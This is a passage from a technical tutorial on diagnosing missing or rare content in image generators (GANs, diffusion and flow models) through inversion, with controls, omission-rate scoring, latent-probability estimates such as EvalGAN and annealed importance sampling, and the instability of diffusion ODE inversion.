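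In the last two tests, the analyst plants the failure and so knows the right answer in advance. Removing a class from the training data tests whether inversion detects a real gap. Hiding a class from the encoder tests more directly whether the search can report a false gap, and does not require a new generator.

Creswell and Bharath came close to a planted test when they inverted handwritten characters from alphabets withheld from the training data. In 2016 the reconstructions were mostly sharp, down to small circles and edges, with one severe failure. In the expanded *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (2018), a different type of GAN, a Wasserstein GAN, reproduced the withheld characters only partly. Removing a class from the training data does not guarantee that the generator can't produce it. New characters share strokes with familiar ones, so a generator may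 be able to draw a character it has never seen. Similarly, a generator trained on pictures of churches without people might still learn something of the human figure from statues.

### When the search can produce more than the generator

The opposite error is to credit the generator with content it never makes. This can happen when the search can choose inputs that ordinary generation does not allow.

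StyleGAN first turns z into another code, w, of 512 numbers, and feeds the same w to every layer. The set of these codes is called W. Many inversion methods instead choose a separate w for each layer, which gives them a larger search space called W+. For the 18-layer StyleGAN that Abdal and colleagues used, this raises the number of adjustable values from 512 to 9,216.

By searching W+, Abdal and colleagues obtained recognisable cats, dogs, cars and paintings from the StyleGAN trained only on faces. Searching W did not give reasonable results. The W+ codes for cats, cars and paintings were about 71, 83 and 104 units from the average face's code, compared with 31 for faces. When Abdal and colleagues blended the codes of two images from different classes, the intermediate images showed outlines of human faces. They suspect that the early layers still create a face and the later layers paint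 over it.

Karras and colleagues object that W+ makes it possible to reproduce images "that should have no latent representation". They search W instead, because its codes correspond to images that the generator could have produced. But even in W, an unrestricted search can reach vectors that no z leads to. StyleGAN also takes random noise as a separate input to vary fine detail. A search that adjusts this noise could use it to copy parts of the photograph. Karras and colleagues adjust the noise but penalise patterns that ordinary noise would not contain.

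Small changes to the recovered code can help expose reconstructions of images unlike the generator's training data. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, report that StyleGAN can reproduce the pixels of such images, but that small changes to the codes then badly distort the picture. They address this by penalising codes that are improbable in normal use.

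Restricting the search again raises the risk of missing an image the generator can produce. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) describes a method that keeps codes close to those the generator normally uses. The method fails to reproduce a woman's earrings and the lettering on a man's hat. Without the other controls, an analyst cannot tell whether the generator or the restriction caused these failures.

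Some methods go further than W+ and change the generator's weights. *Near Perfect GAN Inversion* (2022) first finds the closest image that the original generator can make, then adjusts the weights until that image's latent code reproduces the photograph. Ordinary GAN training continues during the adjustment to keep the generator's other outputs stable. On celebrity faces, the squared error was 0.004, compared with 0.016 for the best method that left the weights unchanged. The adjusted generator reproduced facial tattoos, hairstyles and jewellery that were not in the original training data.

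This is useful for editing photographs, but it in effect trains a new generator on the photograph. The improvement does not measure the original generator's representation error, because changing the weights can also compensate for a bad code.

An analyst can test whether the search is too permissive by inverting images that the generator should not produce, such as cars with a face generator. If those reconstructions are accurate, then seeing a person in another reconstruction is only weak evidence that the generator can draw people. Webster and colleagues report a similar check with slightly distorted photographs. The distortion raised the Progressive GAN's error from 0.0339 to 0.0465. GLO trained on 26,000 faces had an error of 0.0044 with or without the distortion, so a low error from GLO does not show that an image looks like a normal face.

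### Conclusions that the controls permit

The table applies the controls to a photograph of a church with a person in front of it.

| Person in the reconstruction? | Control results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The image comes from an allowed z and unchanged weights | The generator can produce a person in this scene, whatever the other controls show |
| Present | Only layer inversion or W+ produces the person | Undecided, because no ordinary input may lead to this image |
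| Present | The person appears only after changes to the weights | The new generator can produce the person, but the original's ability remains unknown |
| Missing | The search also fails on the generator's own images | None about the generator |
| Missing from full inversion only | The search over z recovers generated images, but layer inversion produces the person | The full generator may have a gap, but the search over z may have missed a match |
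| Missing from held-out photographs only | The search works, and people appear in reconstructions of training photographs | The generator may have memorised people in particular scenes without learning to draw them in new ones |
| Missing even from layer inversion | The search recovers random generated images, but the analyst has tried only one start and penalty | Moderate evidence of a gap, to which the starting point may have contributed |
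| Missing even from layer inversion | The result holds for many starts and weaker penalties, and the search recovers generated images that contain people | Strong evidence that the generator cannot produce this person in this scene, although it can draw some people |

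## Reading and scoring the reconstructions

Once the controls show that the search works, an analyst can compare each photograph with its reconstruction. The final loss is a poor guide to missing objects, because small ones hardly affect it. Scoring each object separately shows which ones are missing and how often.

### Marking each object

The analyst runs the same segmenter on both images, finds the region that an object covers in the photograph, and checks how the segmenter labels that region in the reconstruction. Suppose a person covers 4,000 pixels in the photograph. If the reconstruction has 1,200 pixels labeled as a person in or near the same place, 30% of the person's area remains.

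Five marks cover the usual outcomes. The thresholds below are only suggestions, but the analyst should fix them before looking at any results.

| Mark | What the reconstruction contains |
|---|---|
| Kept | The same kind of object, with at least half its original area |
| Shrunk | The same kind of object, with between a tenth and half its original area |
| Distorted | A recognisable object with a visibly wrong shape or texture |
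| Replaced | A different object in the same place, such as a bush where a person stood |
| Absent | Only background, such as wall, grass or sky |

A segmenter can measure areas, but a person has to judge distortion. That person should see the reconstruction before the photograph, since someone who has just seen a bride may recognise her in a white smear. Many segmenters label a whole crowd as one region, so marking each class once per photograph is simplest.

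The omission rate of a class is the share of photographs containing it whose reconstructions have the mark "absent" or "replaced".

### An invented example

Suppose an analyst takes a random sample of 200 church photographs in which people cover at least 5% of the picture. After inversion, 150 of the reconstructions contain no person. The omission rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.75 ± 0.06,

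or about 69% to 81%. The formula assumes that the photographs are independent. Twenty pictures of the same wedding provide little more information than one, so the analyst should remove near-duplicates first.

The rate needs a comparison with generated images that contain people of similar size. If the search loses the people in 10 of 200 such images, it fails 5% of the time even though a perfect match exists. Suppose it fails equally often on photographs that the generator could match. If u is the share of photographs whose people the generator cannot reproduce, then

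0.75 = u + (1 − u) × 0.05,

which gives u = 74%. If the search instead loses the people in 120 of the 200 generated images, the same calculation gives only 38%. Both figures are too high if the search does worse on photographs than on generated images, which is likely when its encoder has never seen a photograph.

Segmentation errors can also inflate the omission rate. If the segmenter misses 40% of the people in the reconstructions, the 50 it found correspond to about 83 real ones, and the true omission rate is 58%. Checking the 150 apparent omissions by eye would reveal these errors.

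The analyst can also repeat the count for something the generator produces in the right amount, such as trees. If 70% of trees are also missing from reconstructions of photographs, the search or the segmenter is probably at fault.

### What disappeared from churches and bedrooms

Bau and colleagues illustrate the omissions of their church generator with two photographs. The reconstruction of one lacks a large human figure, and the reconstruction of the other lacks the parallel lines of a fence. Two more examples show objects missing from reconstructions by a Progressive GAN trained on bedrooms. Segmentation maps appear beside all four photographs and their reconstructions. They conclude that the generators leave these objects out altogether instead of drawing them badly.

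The four pairs show what an omission looks like, but not how common omissions are. Bau and colleagues chose the photographs as illustrations, not as a random sample. Even if two randomly sampled photographs both lost their people, the true omission rate could be as low as 22%, since at that rate both would lose them about 5% of the time.

The reconstructions in the two bedroom pairs come from the encoder alone, with no search afterwards, so a missing object in them may be the encoder's mistake.

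Larger grids of pictures provide better evidence. They show layer inversions of training photographs, held-out photographs and unrelated scenes, and Bau and colleagues did not pick out the best cases. But the researchers did not mark the objects in these grids or count how many were missing, so the study reports no omission rate for any class. Its counts over 10,000 images instead measure how much of each class the generators produce in ordinary use.

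### Photographs of the wrong kind of scene

Reconstructions of unrelated scenes show what a generator substitutes for things it never learned. Given a dining room, the bedroom generator turned a table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. The church generator produced lower-quality reconstructions of indoor scenes and made them resemble outdoor ones. It recovered more detail from outdoor photographs that contained no church.

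None of this is mode dropping, because the training data did not include such scenes, but it shows why scoring needs object labels. If a reconstruction replaces a white tablecloth with a white bed of similar shape and position, the pixel error can be low even though the object is wrong. A segmenter that recognises both objects would reveal the replacement.

These tests also show that layer inversion does not just copy its input. The bedroom generator reconstructed outdoor photographs poorly. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* gives a similar example with a face generator. When the search had to keep its codes close to normal ones, the reconstructions of a cat and a bedroom contained the outline of a human face.

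### Why people vanish and fountains remain

Bau and colleagues ask why their church generator leaves out people more than fountains, although people are more common in the photographs. They suggest that a GAN can skip classes that are too hard to draw. The loss for an ordinary GAN shows how skipping a class could help the generator. Suppose 10% of photographs contain people, the generator draws everything else perfectly, and the discriminator is as good as possible. The table gives the GAN training loss E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], which the generator is trained to minimize.

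| What the generator does | Value | Cost compared with perfection |
|---|---|---|
| Draws people perfectly | −1.386 | 0 |
| Leaves people out | −1.314 | 0.072 |
| Draws people who always look fake | −1.248 | 0.139 |

Training penalizes the generator about half as much for leaving people out as for drawing them badly. The discriminator can immediately tell that an image with a badly drawn person is fake, but a church without people looks like most real photographs of churches. The discriminator can only learn that such images are slightly too common among generated images, so it rates each one 47% likely to be real instead of 50%. If the generator can easily draw convincing fountains but not convincing people, it may do best by drawing the fountains and leaving out the people.

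This explanation is plausible but unproven. No measurement shows that people were harder for this generator to produce than fountains. Progressive GAN's standard training recipe also uses a different loss, the Wasserstein loss, which depends on how far generated images are from real ones. Under that loss, producing a nearly correct person could give the generator a lower loss than leaving the person out.

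Other work explains why GANs drop content. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) points out that a GAN can in effect model only some of the training examples. Methods that maximise likelihood cannot, because they multiply the probability densities of all the training examples, so one very low density makes the whole product low. The paper also cites a proof that a discriminator of moderate size cannot in general detect dropped modes. These arguments explain how a GAN can drop content without being penalised, but not why it would drop people in particular.

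*Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) attributes mode dropping to randomness in training. Removing that randomness largely prevented dropping, even though the loss and the distribution of latent codes stayed the same. The loss therefore doesn't make dropping unavoidable, which counts against explanations based on the loss alone. But the experiment doesn't explain why randomness would hurt one class more than another.

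Generators do not always drop rare subjects, either. *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes a GAN trained on celebrity faces with varying shares of men. Even when men made up 2% of the training photographs, an attribute classifier found men among the generated faces. However, a generator that has learned to draw women's faces has already learned most of what it needs to draw men's, while a church generator can use much less of what it learned from stone walls to draw people.

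Research on text-to-image models has found causes of missing objects that cannot apply to the church generator, which takes no text. *Follow the Flow* (2025) finds that sometimes the text encoder represents the object poorly, and sometimes the diffusion model fails to draw an object that the encoder represents well. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds signs of an omission in the model's internal representation of the prompt and uses them to bring back missing objects without retraining. The model must therefore have been able to draw at least some of what it left out.

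A direct test would be to train new church generators on photographs in which people and fountains appear equally often and at similar sizes. If people still disappeared more often than fountains, neither frequency nor size could be the reason.

### Reconstructing 50,000 photographs

Liu and colleagues tested whether their self-conditioned GAN, which learns to generate each of 100 clusters of photographs, leaves out less than an ordinary GAN. Their training method removes the advantage of leaving things out, because the discriminator learns to reject any image that does not belong in the given cluster. In a cluster of photographs with people, an image without people is an obvious fake. In the example above, the penalty for leaving people out then rises from 0.072 to 0.139, the same as for drawing them badly. Liu and colleagues used the ordinary GAN loss with an added regularisation term,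 so the calculation fits their generators better than it fits Progressive GAN.

They inverted both GANs on 50,000 randomly chosen training photographs from Places365 and measured the LPIPS distance between each photograph and its reconstruction. The average was 0.433 for the self-conditioned GAN, 18% lower than the ordinary GAN's 0.528.

Liu and colleagues also compared reconstructions from early and late in training. The self-conditioned GAN learned to reproduce wheels, and its cars, buildings and indoor objects improved. The ordinary GAN reconstructed most photographs poorly throughout.

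With so many photographs, the choice of sample is unlikely to explain the difference. The search also minimised a different loss from LPIPS, so the LPIPS score doesn't only measure how well the search minimised its loss. However, part of the improvement may come from easier inversion, because the search can start from a suitable cluster in the self-conditioned GAN, while the ordinary GAN has no clusters. Comparing the two GANs' LPIPS scores on their own generated images would show how much this matters.

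The experiment supports the idea that forcing a GAN to cover each cluster reduces omissions in general. Liu and colleagues do not break down the scores by class, so the experiment doesn't show whether people in particular reappeared in the images.

### How an average hides a lost class

An average reconstruction error can improve while a class disappears. Suppose people appear in 5% of photographs, and a new generator loses them completely, which raises the LPIPS of those photographs by 0.10. If it also reconstructs all other photographs slightly better, lowering their LPIPS by 0.01, the average changes by

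0.05 × 0.10 − 0.95 × 0.01 = −0.0045.

The new generator gets a better score even though it has lost every person. The omission rate for people would rise to 100%.

Averages over labels have the same problem. In *InvGAN*, Ghosh, Zietlow and colleagues (2021) trained GANs whose discriminators also learn to predict an image's latent code. To test whether reconstructions preserve meaning, they trained classifiers for 20 attributes of celebrity faces. Classifiers trained on original photographs had an average precision of 0.81 on other original photographs, and those trained on reconstructions scored 0.79 on the same test.

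Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the reconstructions preserved the meaning of the images. That may be true of most attributes, but a drop of 0.02 in an average over 20 attributes could mean that 19 stayed the same and one fell by 0.40. Separate scores for each attribute would show whether this happened.

### Hats, microphones, earrings and turned heads

In the same study, Ghosh and colleagues found that hats, microphones and background details tended to come out worse than the rest of the picture in reconstructions of face images. The reconstruction error stopped falling during training even when they gave it a high weight. They took this as a sign that even well-designed generators such as StyleGAN and BigGAN lack the capacity to cover all the data.

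However, their network predicts each code in a single step, so some of these failures may come from the predictor rather than the generator. Starting a gradient search from the predicted code would help separate the two.

*In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* reported similar failures two years later. Its method struggled with earrings, the lettering on a hat, and faces turned far from the camera. The paper attributes these failures to how much such pictures differ from the training set. Unlike a missing earring, a turned face is still there but in the wrong shape, so an analyst would mark it as distorted and not count it towards an omission rate.

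Another experiment in that paper let the encoder set StyleGAN's noise inputs as well as the code. With only the coarsest noise, the squared error on faces was 0.068. With the noise at every resolution, the error fell to 0.00038, and even complicated backgrounds reappeared in the reconstructions. But the encoder was using 181,920 numbers, nearly all of them noise values, to describe an image of 196,608 values, so an earring that reappears in such a reconstruction may be little more than a copy of the photograph.

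These observations come from a few example photographs of faces and their reconstructions. Neither paper gives the share of hats or earrings that disappeared.

### Predicting which regions will invert poorly

Inverting thousands of photographs is slow, so it would help to know in advance which parts are likely to fail. In *Spatially-Adaptive Multilayer Selection for GAN Inversion and Editing*, Parmar, Li and colleagues train a network to predict this from the photograph alone:

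1. Invert 10,000 training photographs in five ways. One searches StyleGAN2's W+ space, and the other four search the outputs of progressively later layers.
2. For each inversion, make a map of the LPIPS error across the image.
3. Train a network to predict all five error maps from the photograph.
4. Use a segmenter to divide a new photograph into regions, and average the predicted errors within each one.
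5. For each region, choose the earliest option whose predicted error is acceptable.

In one example from a car generator, the car and the sky invert well in W+, but shrubs and fences need later layers. Parmar and colleagues suggest this is because shrubs and fences are less common in the training photographs and the car partly hides them. Fences were also among the objects that disappeared from Bau and colleagues' church images, although the two studies used different generators and searches.

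The evaluation compared the method with searching W+ for the whole image, using 1,000 photographs of each category. Users also chose which of two reconstructions they preferred, in 1,500 comparisons per category.

| Photographs | LPIPS with W+ everywhere | LPIPS with predicted layers | Users who preferred predicted layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.24 | 0.16 | 72.0% |
| Horses | 0.34 | 0.23 | 75.3% |
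| Cats | 0.35 | 0.22 | 79.5% |

On faces, which have fewer difficult regions, LPIPS fell from 0.20 to 0.13.

These results show that the whole method works, but they test the predictions only indirectly. Later layers reproduce any region of a photograph more accurately, so even a poor predictor could lower the error by sending enough regions to them. A stricter test would compare the predicted and actual error maps on new photographs, or shuffle the layer choices among regions and measure how much worse the reconstructions become.

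An analyst looking for gaps could average the predicted errors for each object class over a large collection of photographs, then invert only photographs of the classes with the highest averages. But the predictor learned from real searches, so it reproduces their mistakes. If those searches often missed fences that the generator could draw, the predictor will also mark fences as difficult.

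## Telling missing content from rare content

A good reconstruction shows that some code produces the image, but not how likely the generator is to produce it. An analyst also needs the latent probability, which is the chance that a randomly drawn code gives nearly the same image as the reconstruction.

Suppose a generator produces one kind of image once in 10,000 draws on average. The chance that a sample of 10,000 contains none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, even though the generator can produce it. Recall would not help, because it hardly changes when content becomes rare.

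The opposite mistake is to invert a photograph successfully and conclude that users will see such images. Many generators take a code of 512 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The typical length of such a code is √512, or about 22.6, and nearly all codes have lengths between 20 and 25. If a search returns a code of length 40, the image is in the range, but the chance of drawing a code at least that long is below 1 in 10^109. A code of ordinary length might still give a similar image, so the analyst should repeat the search with a limit on length. (Some generators rescale every code to a fixed length, which makes this check unnecessary.)

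### Reconstruction loss on held-out photographs

Xiang and Li (2017), in *On the Effects of Batch and Weight Normalization in Generative Adversarial Networks*, scored GANs by how well they reproduce photographs held out of training:

L_rec = (1/m) × Σᵢ min over z of ‖G(z) − xᵢ‖²,

where x₁, …, x_m are the photographs. They also divided by the number of pixel values, so that images of different sizes are comparable. Each search started from a code of all zeros and took 2,000 gradient steps in the final evaluation.

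Reconstruction loss can expose a decline in variety that is hard to see. One face generator produced better-looking individual faces after 120,000 training iterations than after 30,500, but its reconstruction loss was higher. A closer look at the samples showed that colours and expressions had become less varied.

However, the formula doesn't include the probability of any code. Suppose someone keeps a generator's weights but changes the distribution of its codes, so that people appear a thousand times less often. The reconstruction loss stays the same, because the best code for each photograph still exists.

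The loss also depends on how long the search runs. On CIFAR-10, Xiang and Li compared one GAN at two stages of training. With 50 search steps, the loss rose from 0.0109 to 0.0142, as if the generator had got worse, but with 2,000 steps it fell from 0.0035 to 0.0033. They acknowledge this dependence as a weakness of the method.

### EvalGAN

Sánchez-Martín, Olmos and Perez-Cruz (2019), in *Out-of-Sample Testing for GANs*, measure reconstruction quality and latent probability separately. Their method, EvalGAN, works as follows for a normal prior:

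1. Search for the code whose image is closest to the photograph, but shorten the code whenever its length exceeds √d, where d is the number of values in the code.
2. Repeat the search from other starting points to check that it finds the same image. In the examples they show, ten starts gave similar reconstructions.
3. Record the difference between the photograph and the reconstruction as the reconstruction quality.
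4. Add random noise of standard deviation s to the recovered code, up to 10,000 times, and generate an image from each noisy code. Count the images that stay almost identical to the reconstruction, with a typical pixel error below 1% of the full range.
5. Increase s until fewer than 100 images pass this test.
6. Estimate the latent probability p from

   log p ≈ log(share that pass) + d × log s − log Z,

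   where Z is the same for every image.

The last three steps measure how large a region of codes around the solution gives the same picture. If the picture stays the same when the code changes a lot, the region is large and random draws land in it more often. Step 4 compares images with the reconstruction instead of the photograph, so a poor reconstruction does not automatically lower the estimate.

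The limit in step 1 was essential. Without it, almost all the codes recovered for CIFAR-10 images, including training images, were too long for sampling ever to produce. With the limit, reconstructions were noticeably worse when codes had many values.

Sánchez-Martín and colleagues then plotted latent probability against reconstruction quality for 400 CIFAR-10 test images, using a GAN with codes of 256 numbers. Images with simple textures and large uniform backgrounds had better reconstructions and higher probabilities. The few most probable images were about 10^125 times more likely than those at the peak of the distribution, and 10^175 times more likely than the least probable ones. The researchers interpret the high extreme as over-representation and the low extreme as mode dropping.

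The ratios are so large because the estimate raises s to the power of 256. If one picture tolerates noise of 0.04 and another only 0.01, the estimated ratio is 4^256, or about 10^154.

On celebrity faces, the most probable reconstructions were plain faces with soft smiles, and the least probable showed people in unusual poses or wearing glasses or hats. The limited search tended to simplify such photographs, adding a soft smile or removing glasses, hats and even a microphone. The unlimited search tended to keep part of these features. The generator can therefore produce at least some trace of a hat, but perhaps only from codes that sampling would not reach. The limited search may also have missed a suitable code.

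### Annealed importance sampling

Unlike many diffusion models, a GAN offers no direct way to compute the likelihood of a photograph. Its outputs form a thin surface in the space of all images, so the probability density is zero at any photograph off that surface. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, avoid this by assuming that each pixel of G(z) also receives normal noise with variance σ². The likelihood of a photograph x is then

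p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz,

the average, over all random codes, of how readily the noise would turn G(z) into x.

Drawing codes at random and averaging works badly, because almost none of them gives an image near x. Annealed importance sampling (AIS) approaches the photograph gradually:

1. Draw a code from the prior and give it a weight of 1.
2. Raise a number β from 0 to 1 in many small steps. At each step, the target distribution for codes is proportional to p(z) × p(x | z)^β, so matching the photograph matters slightly more each time.
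3. At each step, multiply the weight by p(x | z) raised to the power of the increase in β. Then move the code at random, using a rule that leaves the target distribution unchanged.
4. Run this procedure several times and average the final weights. The average is an unbiased estimate of p(x), and the final codes show which images the generator offers as matches.

Wu and colleagues used 10,000 steps and 16 runs for each handwritten digit. They tested the estimates on generated digits, for which they knew the true code. Running the procedure backwards from that code gives an upper limit on the log-likelihood, while the forward run gives a lower limit. The limits differed by at most about 1.5 nats (units of natural logarithm) for five of their six networks and by about 10 for a GAN with 50-number codes.

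Twos were rare but reachable for that GAN. Of 100 samples, 37 were ones and only one was a two. Yet when Wu and colleagues used AIS to find matches for 100 twos from the training data, every match was a two, with only some differences in style. A smaller GAN with 10-number codes failed to match many of the same twos and produced a 1, 4, 7, 8 or 9 instead. Its samples looked about as good as the larger GAN's, so looking at them would not have revealed the difference.

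The smaller GAN may still be able to draw twos in another style. AIS favours the image with the lowest pixel error, and a seven could have a lower error than those twos.

The likelihood itself is much less useful for finding rare content. The larger GAN averaged a log-likelihood of 627 nats on test digits. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reproduce its training images, averaged 991 with a generator of the same size. Wu and colleagues calculate that producing a digit ten times too rarely lowers the log-likelihood by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so the wrong mix of digits cannot explain the 364-nat gap between the two models.

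A poor match lowers a digit's log-likelihood far more than rarity does. If the assumed noise has variance 0.01, an extra squared error of just 0.001 per pixel lowers it by 39 nats over the digit's 784 pixels. Making the digit 10^17 times rarer would have the same effect.

### The assumed noise level

Sánchez-Martín and colleagues object that the choice of σ² can decide which photograph seems more likely. Take two photographs, A and B. The closest image to A comes from 1 code in 100 and has a total squared error of 4. B has an exact match, but only 1 code in a million produces it. If we ignore all other images, the likelihood is proportional to

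share of codes × exp(−squared error / 2σ²).

For the same generator, B is about 49,000 times more likely than A when σ² = 0.1, but A is about 1,350 times more likely than B when σ² = 1.

Wu and colleagues measured how much the noise level matters by choosing the best level for each digit separately. This raised the average log-likelihood of their GANs by 52 to 91 nats. The best level was lower for ones than for twos, so using a single level can distort comparisons between digits. The gain in log-likelihood was too small to explain the gap between the GANs and the autoencoders.

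Huang, Makhzani and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models*, avoid choosing one noise level. Raising p(x | z) to the power β has the same effect on the target as changing the noise variance to σ²/β, so a single AIS run passes through a range of noise levels. They use the intermediate results to plot the distortion, which is the average error of the matches, against the rate, which is the information needed to pick out their codes from the prior. Content that appears once in 10,000 draws needs about 13 bits, because 2^13 is roughly 10,000. A photograph of rare content should therefore have high distortion at low rates and low distortion once the rate is high enough. If the content is missing, the distortion should stay high at every rate.

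To test whether the rate-distortion curve can be used to distinguish faults, Huang and colleagues damaged an autoencoder trained on digits in two ways. They first changed its prior so that it produced garbage 99% of the time. The log-likelihood fell by at most 4.6 nats, but the distortion at low rates became clearly worse. They then blurred the outputs of the original network, which raised the distortion at high rates. Blurring also slightly lowered the distortion at low rates, so distortion there does not depend on frequency alone.

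### Why plain images seem so likely

A high likelihood does not mean that a generator produces such images. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (Friedman and Weiss, 2024) applied AIS to a StyleGAN-XL trained only on photographs of blue herons. Single-colour images and photographs of house numbers had higher likelihoods than photographs of herons. Among the heron photographs, those with large flat areas tended to have higher likelihoods.

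They set the noise variance to the average squared reconstruction error on training images. For StyleGAN-XL on ImageNet this was 0.021, or typical pixel noise of about 14% of the full range. Noise this strong can hide fine detail, so the generator probably only has to match the rough colours of a plain image to give it a high likelihood.

Plain images have an advantage in EvalGAN too. Suppose half of a generator's images show aeroplanes against a clear sky, in 10 distinguishable versions, and half show frogs in undergrowth, in a million versions. Each aeroplane picture is then 100,000 times more likely than each frog picture, although the two subjects are equally common. If the training photographs have the same mix, the generator has learned it perfectly. The huge ratios in EvalGAN's results therefore do not show that a generator under-produces detailed subjects by anything close to those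 factors.

A fairer comparison uses the generator's own images as the baseline. Friedman and Weiss estimated the likelihoods of generated images and found the interval that contains the average likelihood of 50 generated images 95% of the time. The average for training photographs fell outside this interval for every GAN they tested, so plain backgrounds alone don't explain the difference between photographs and generated images. An analyst using EvalGAN could similarly compare a photograph of people with generated images of equally detailed scenes.

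### Combining reconstruction quality with latent probability

The table applies only if the search passed its controls. Latent probability is "high" or "low" compared with that of the generator's own images with a similar amount of detail.

| | High latent probability | Low latent probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reconstruction** | The generator readily produces this image. No remedy is needed unless it appears too often, in which case training can use such photographs less. | The generator can produce this image but rarely does. Change how it draws codes, or train on such photographs more often. |
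| **Poor reconstruction** | The closest match is a common image without the content, such as an empty church. Add photographs of the content, or change the training method if there are already plenty. | Even the closest match is unusual. Add similar photographs and give them more weight in training. |

The probability is that of the reconstruction, not the original photograph. If a church photograph includes a person but its reconstruction doesn't, a high probability means only that empty churches are common.

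Changing how the generator draws codes is the easiest remedy because it needs no retraining. An analyst can invert photographs that contain people and then draw new codes near the recovered ones. This will not help if no code makes the generator produce people, and the new images may resemble the chosen photographs in other ways.

Rebalancing the training data has some experimental support. In *Improved BiGAN training with marginal likelihood equalization*, Sánchez-Martín, Olmos and Perez-Cruz (2019) trained a GAN together with an encoder and repeatedly ranked the training images by how well the pair reproduced them. On CIFAR-10, they drew half of each training batch evenly and the other half mostly from the worst-reproduced images. By their formula, the image at the bottom of the ranking appeared about 14 times as often as one in the middle. Recall more than doubled, and precision dropped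 slightly.

They ranked images by reconstruction quality because it correlated with latent probability and took much less computation. This gives extra weight to both missing and rare content, but it can overlook an image that the generator reproduces well and almost never samples. *Self-Diagnosing GAN* (2021) describes a way to find under-represented images without inversion, by recording a score for every training image during a first phase of training. This takes little extra time or memory.

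## Applying the analysis to diffusion and flow models

A GAN may be unable to produce some content, or may produce it only very rarely. In a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, content that seems to be missing is nearly always just very rare, because ideally every possible image has some starting noise that leads to it. An analyst can find that noise without a search by running the sampling process backwards from the photograph.

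### Running the sampling equation backwards

Deterministic sampling follows an equation from noise to image. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) writes the equation in the form that many recent text-to-image models use. Take an image X from the model's distribution and independent random noise Z of the same size, and mix them:

X_t = (1 − t)X + tZ.

The mixture is a clean image at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The equation is

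dx/dt = v(x, t), where v(x, t) = E[Z − X | X_t = x].

The velocity v is the direction from image to noise, averaged over all pairs of image and noise whose mixture at time t is x. A flow model learns v directly. A diffusion model usually predicts the noise, but its prediction can be converted into a velocity, so the same analysis covers both.

Sampling starts at t = 1 with random noise z and follows the equation down to t = 0, which gives the image G(z). Inversion follows the same equation from a photograph at t = 0 up to t = 1. If v varies smoothly, the paths of two different images never meet, so each image leads back to its own noise.

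A perfect reconstruction shows that a model can produce an output, but not that it is likely to. Suppose a model produces single numbers instead of images, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Solving the equation gives G(z) = 0.1z. Inverting the value 1 gives z = 10, and G(10) = 1, so the reconstruction is perfect. But a standard normal draw reaches 10 only about once in 10^23 tries, so in practice users won't see the value 1.

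Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that, in common kinds of diffusion model with deterministic solvers, each possible output can be produced by some input, for almost every setting of the weights.

With a diffusion or flow model, some input can produce the people in any photograph, so even a bad reconstruction doesn't show that the model can't generate them. The test that Bau and colleagues applied to GANs therefore doesn't work for these models.

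### Why reconstructions still go wrong

A computer can only follow the equation in finite steps. The simplest solver, Euler's method, replaces x with x + h × v(x, t), where h is the step size. It treats the velocity as constant during each step, which introduces a small error. In the one-dimensional example, ten steps take the value 1 to z = 6.2 instead of 10, and ten steps back return 0.38 instead of 1. With 100 steps in each direction, the returned value is 0.91.

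Some reconstructions of photographs are bad even with many steps. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* argues that small errors in the recovered noise grow when the model turns the noise back into an image. It measures this growth with an instability coefficient,

A(z, n) = ‖G(z + n) − G(z)‖ / ‖n‖,

where n is a small change to the noise. Errors grow if the coefficient is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. In the example above it is 0.1 everywhere, so even the improbable value 1 is stable.

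The coefficient becomes large in the gaps between clusters of likely outputs. Suppose half of a model's outputs cluster around −1 and half around 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The noise z = 0 gives the output 0, halfway between the clusters. Changing the noise to 0.001 moves the output to 0.21, a coefficient of about 210. Near an output of 1, the coefficient is only 0.4. Few noise values lead into the gap, so the equation spreads them over a wide range of outputs.

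To test this on a real model, the researchers inverted and regenerated 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 500 Euler steps in each direction. They estimated each photograph's coefficient by slightly changing its recovered noise and regenerating the image. Photographs with higher coefficients tended to have larger reconstruction errors. The pattern also appeared with a more accurate solver in two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and in FLUX.1-dev, another text-to-image model. The paper plots these relationships and reports that the one for Stable Diffusion 3.5 is significant, but its text gives no correlation coefficient, so their strength is hard to judge.

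The experiment supports a link between instability and error. It doesn't test the link between error and low probability, because nobody measured how probable each photograph was under the model. Busy scenes might have both high coefficients and large errors, however common they are.

The paper also offers a proof. As the number of pixels grows without limit, the probability that a real image has an average coefficient above any fixed level approaches 1. (The average is a geometric mean over the directions in which the noise can change.) The proof relies on these assumptions:

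- Real images include every possible arrangement of pixel values, with a probability density that never falls below some positive minimum.
- The model's images lie mostly in small, well-separated neighbourhoods, one around each training image.
- The number of training images stays fixed while the number of pixels grows.

The assumption about real images is very strong. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the space of all images has a volume of 1, and nearly all of it looks like static. With a minimum density of 0.01, at least about 1 in 100 real photographs would therefore be static. The assumption about neighbourhoods describes a model that produces little besides near-copies of its training images. The proof shows how instability can arise, but not how often it will affect ordinary photographs of ordinary size.

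Another theorem in the paper gives an upper bound on the reconstruction error that rises with the coefficient. A higher bound allows larger errors but doesn't mean that they occur.

### Reconstruction error as a sign of low probability

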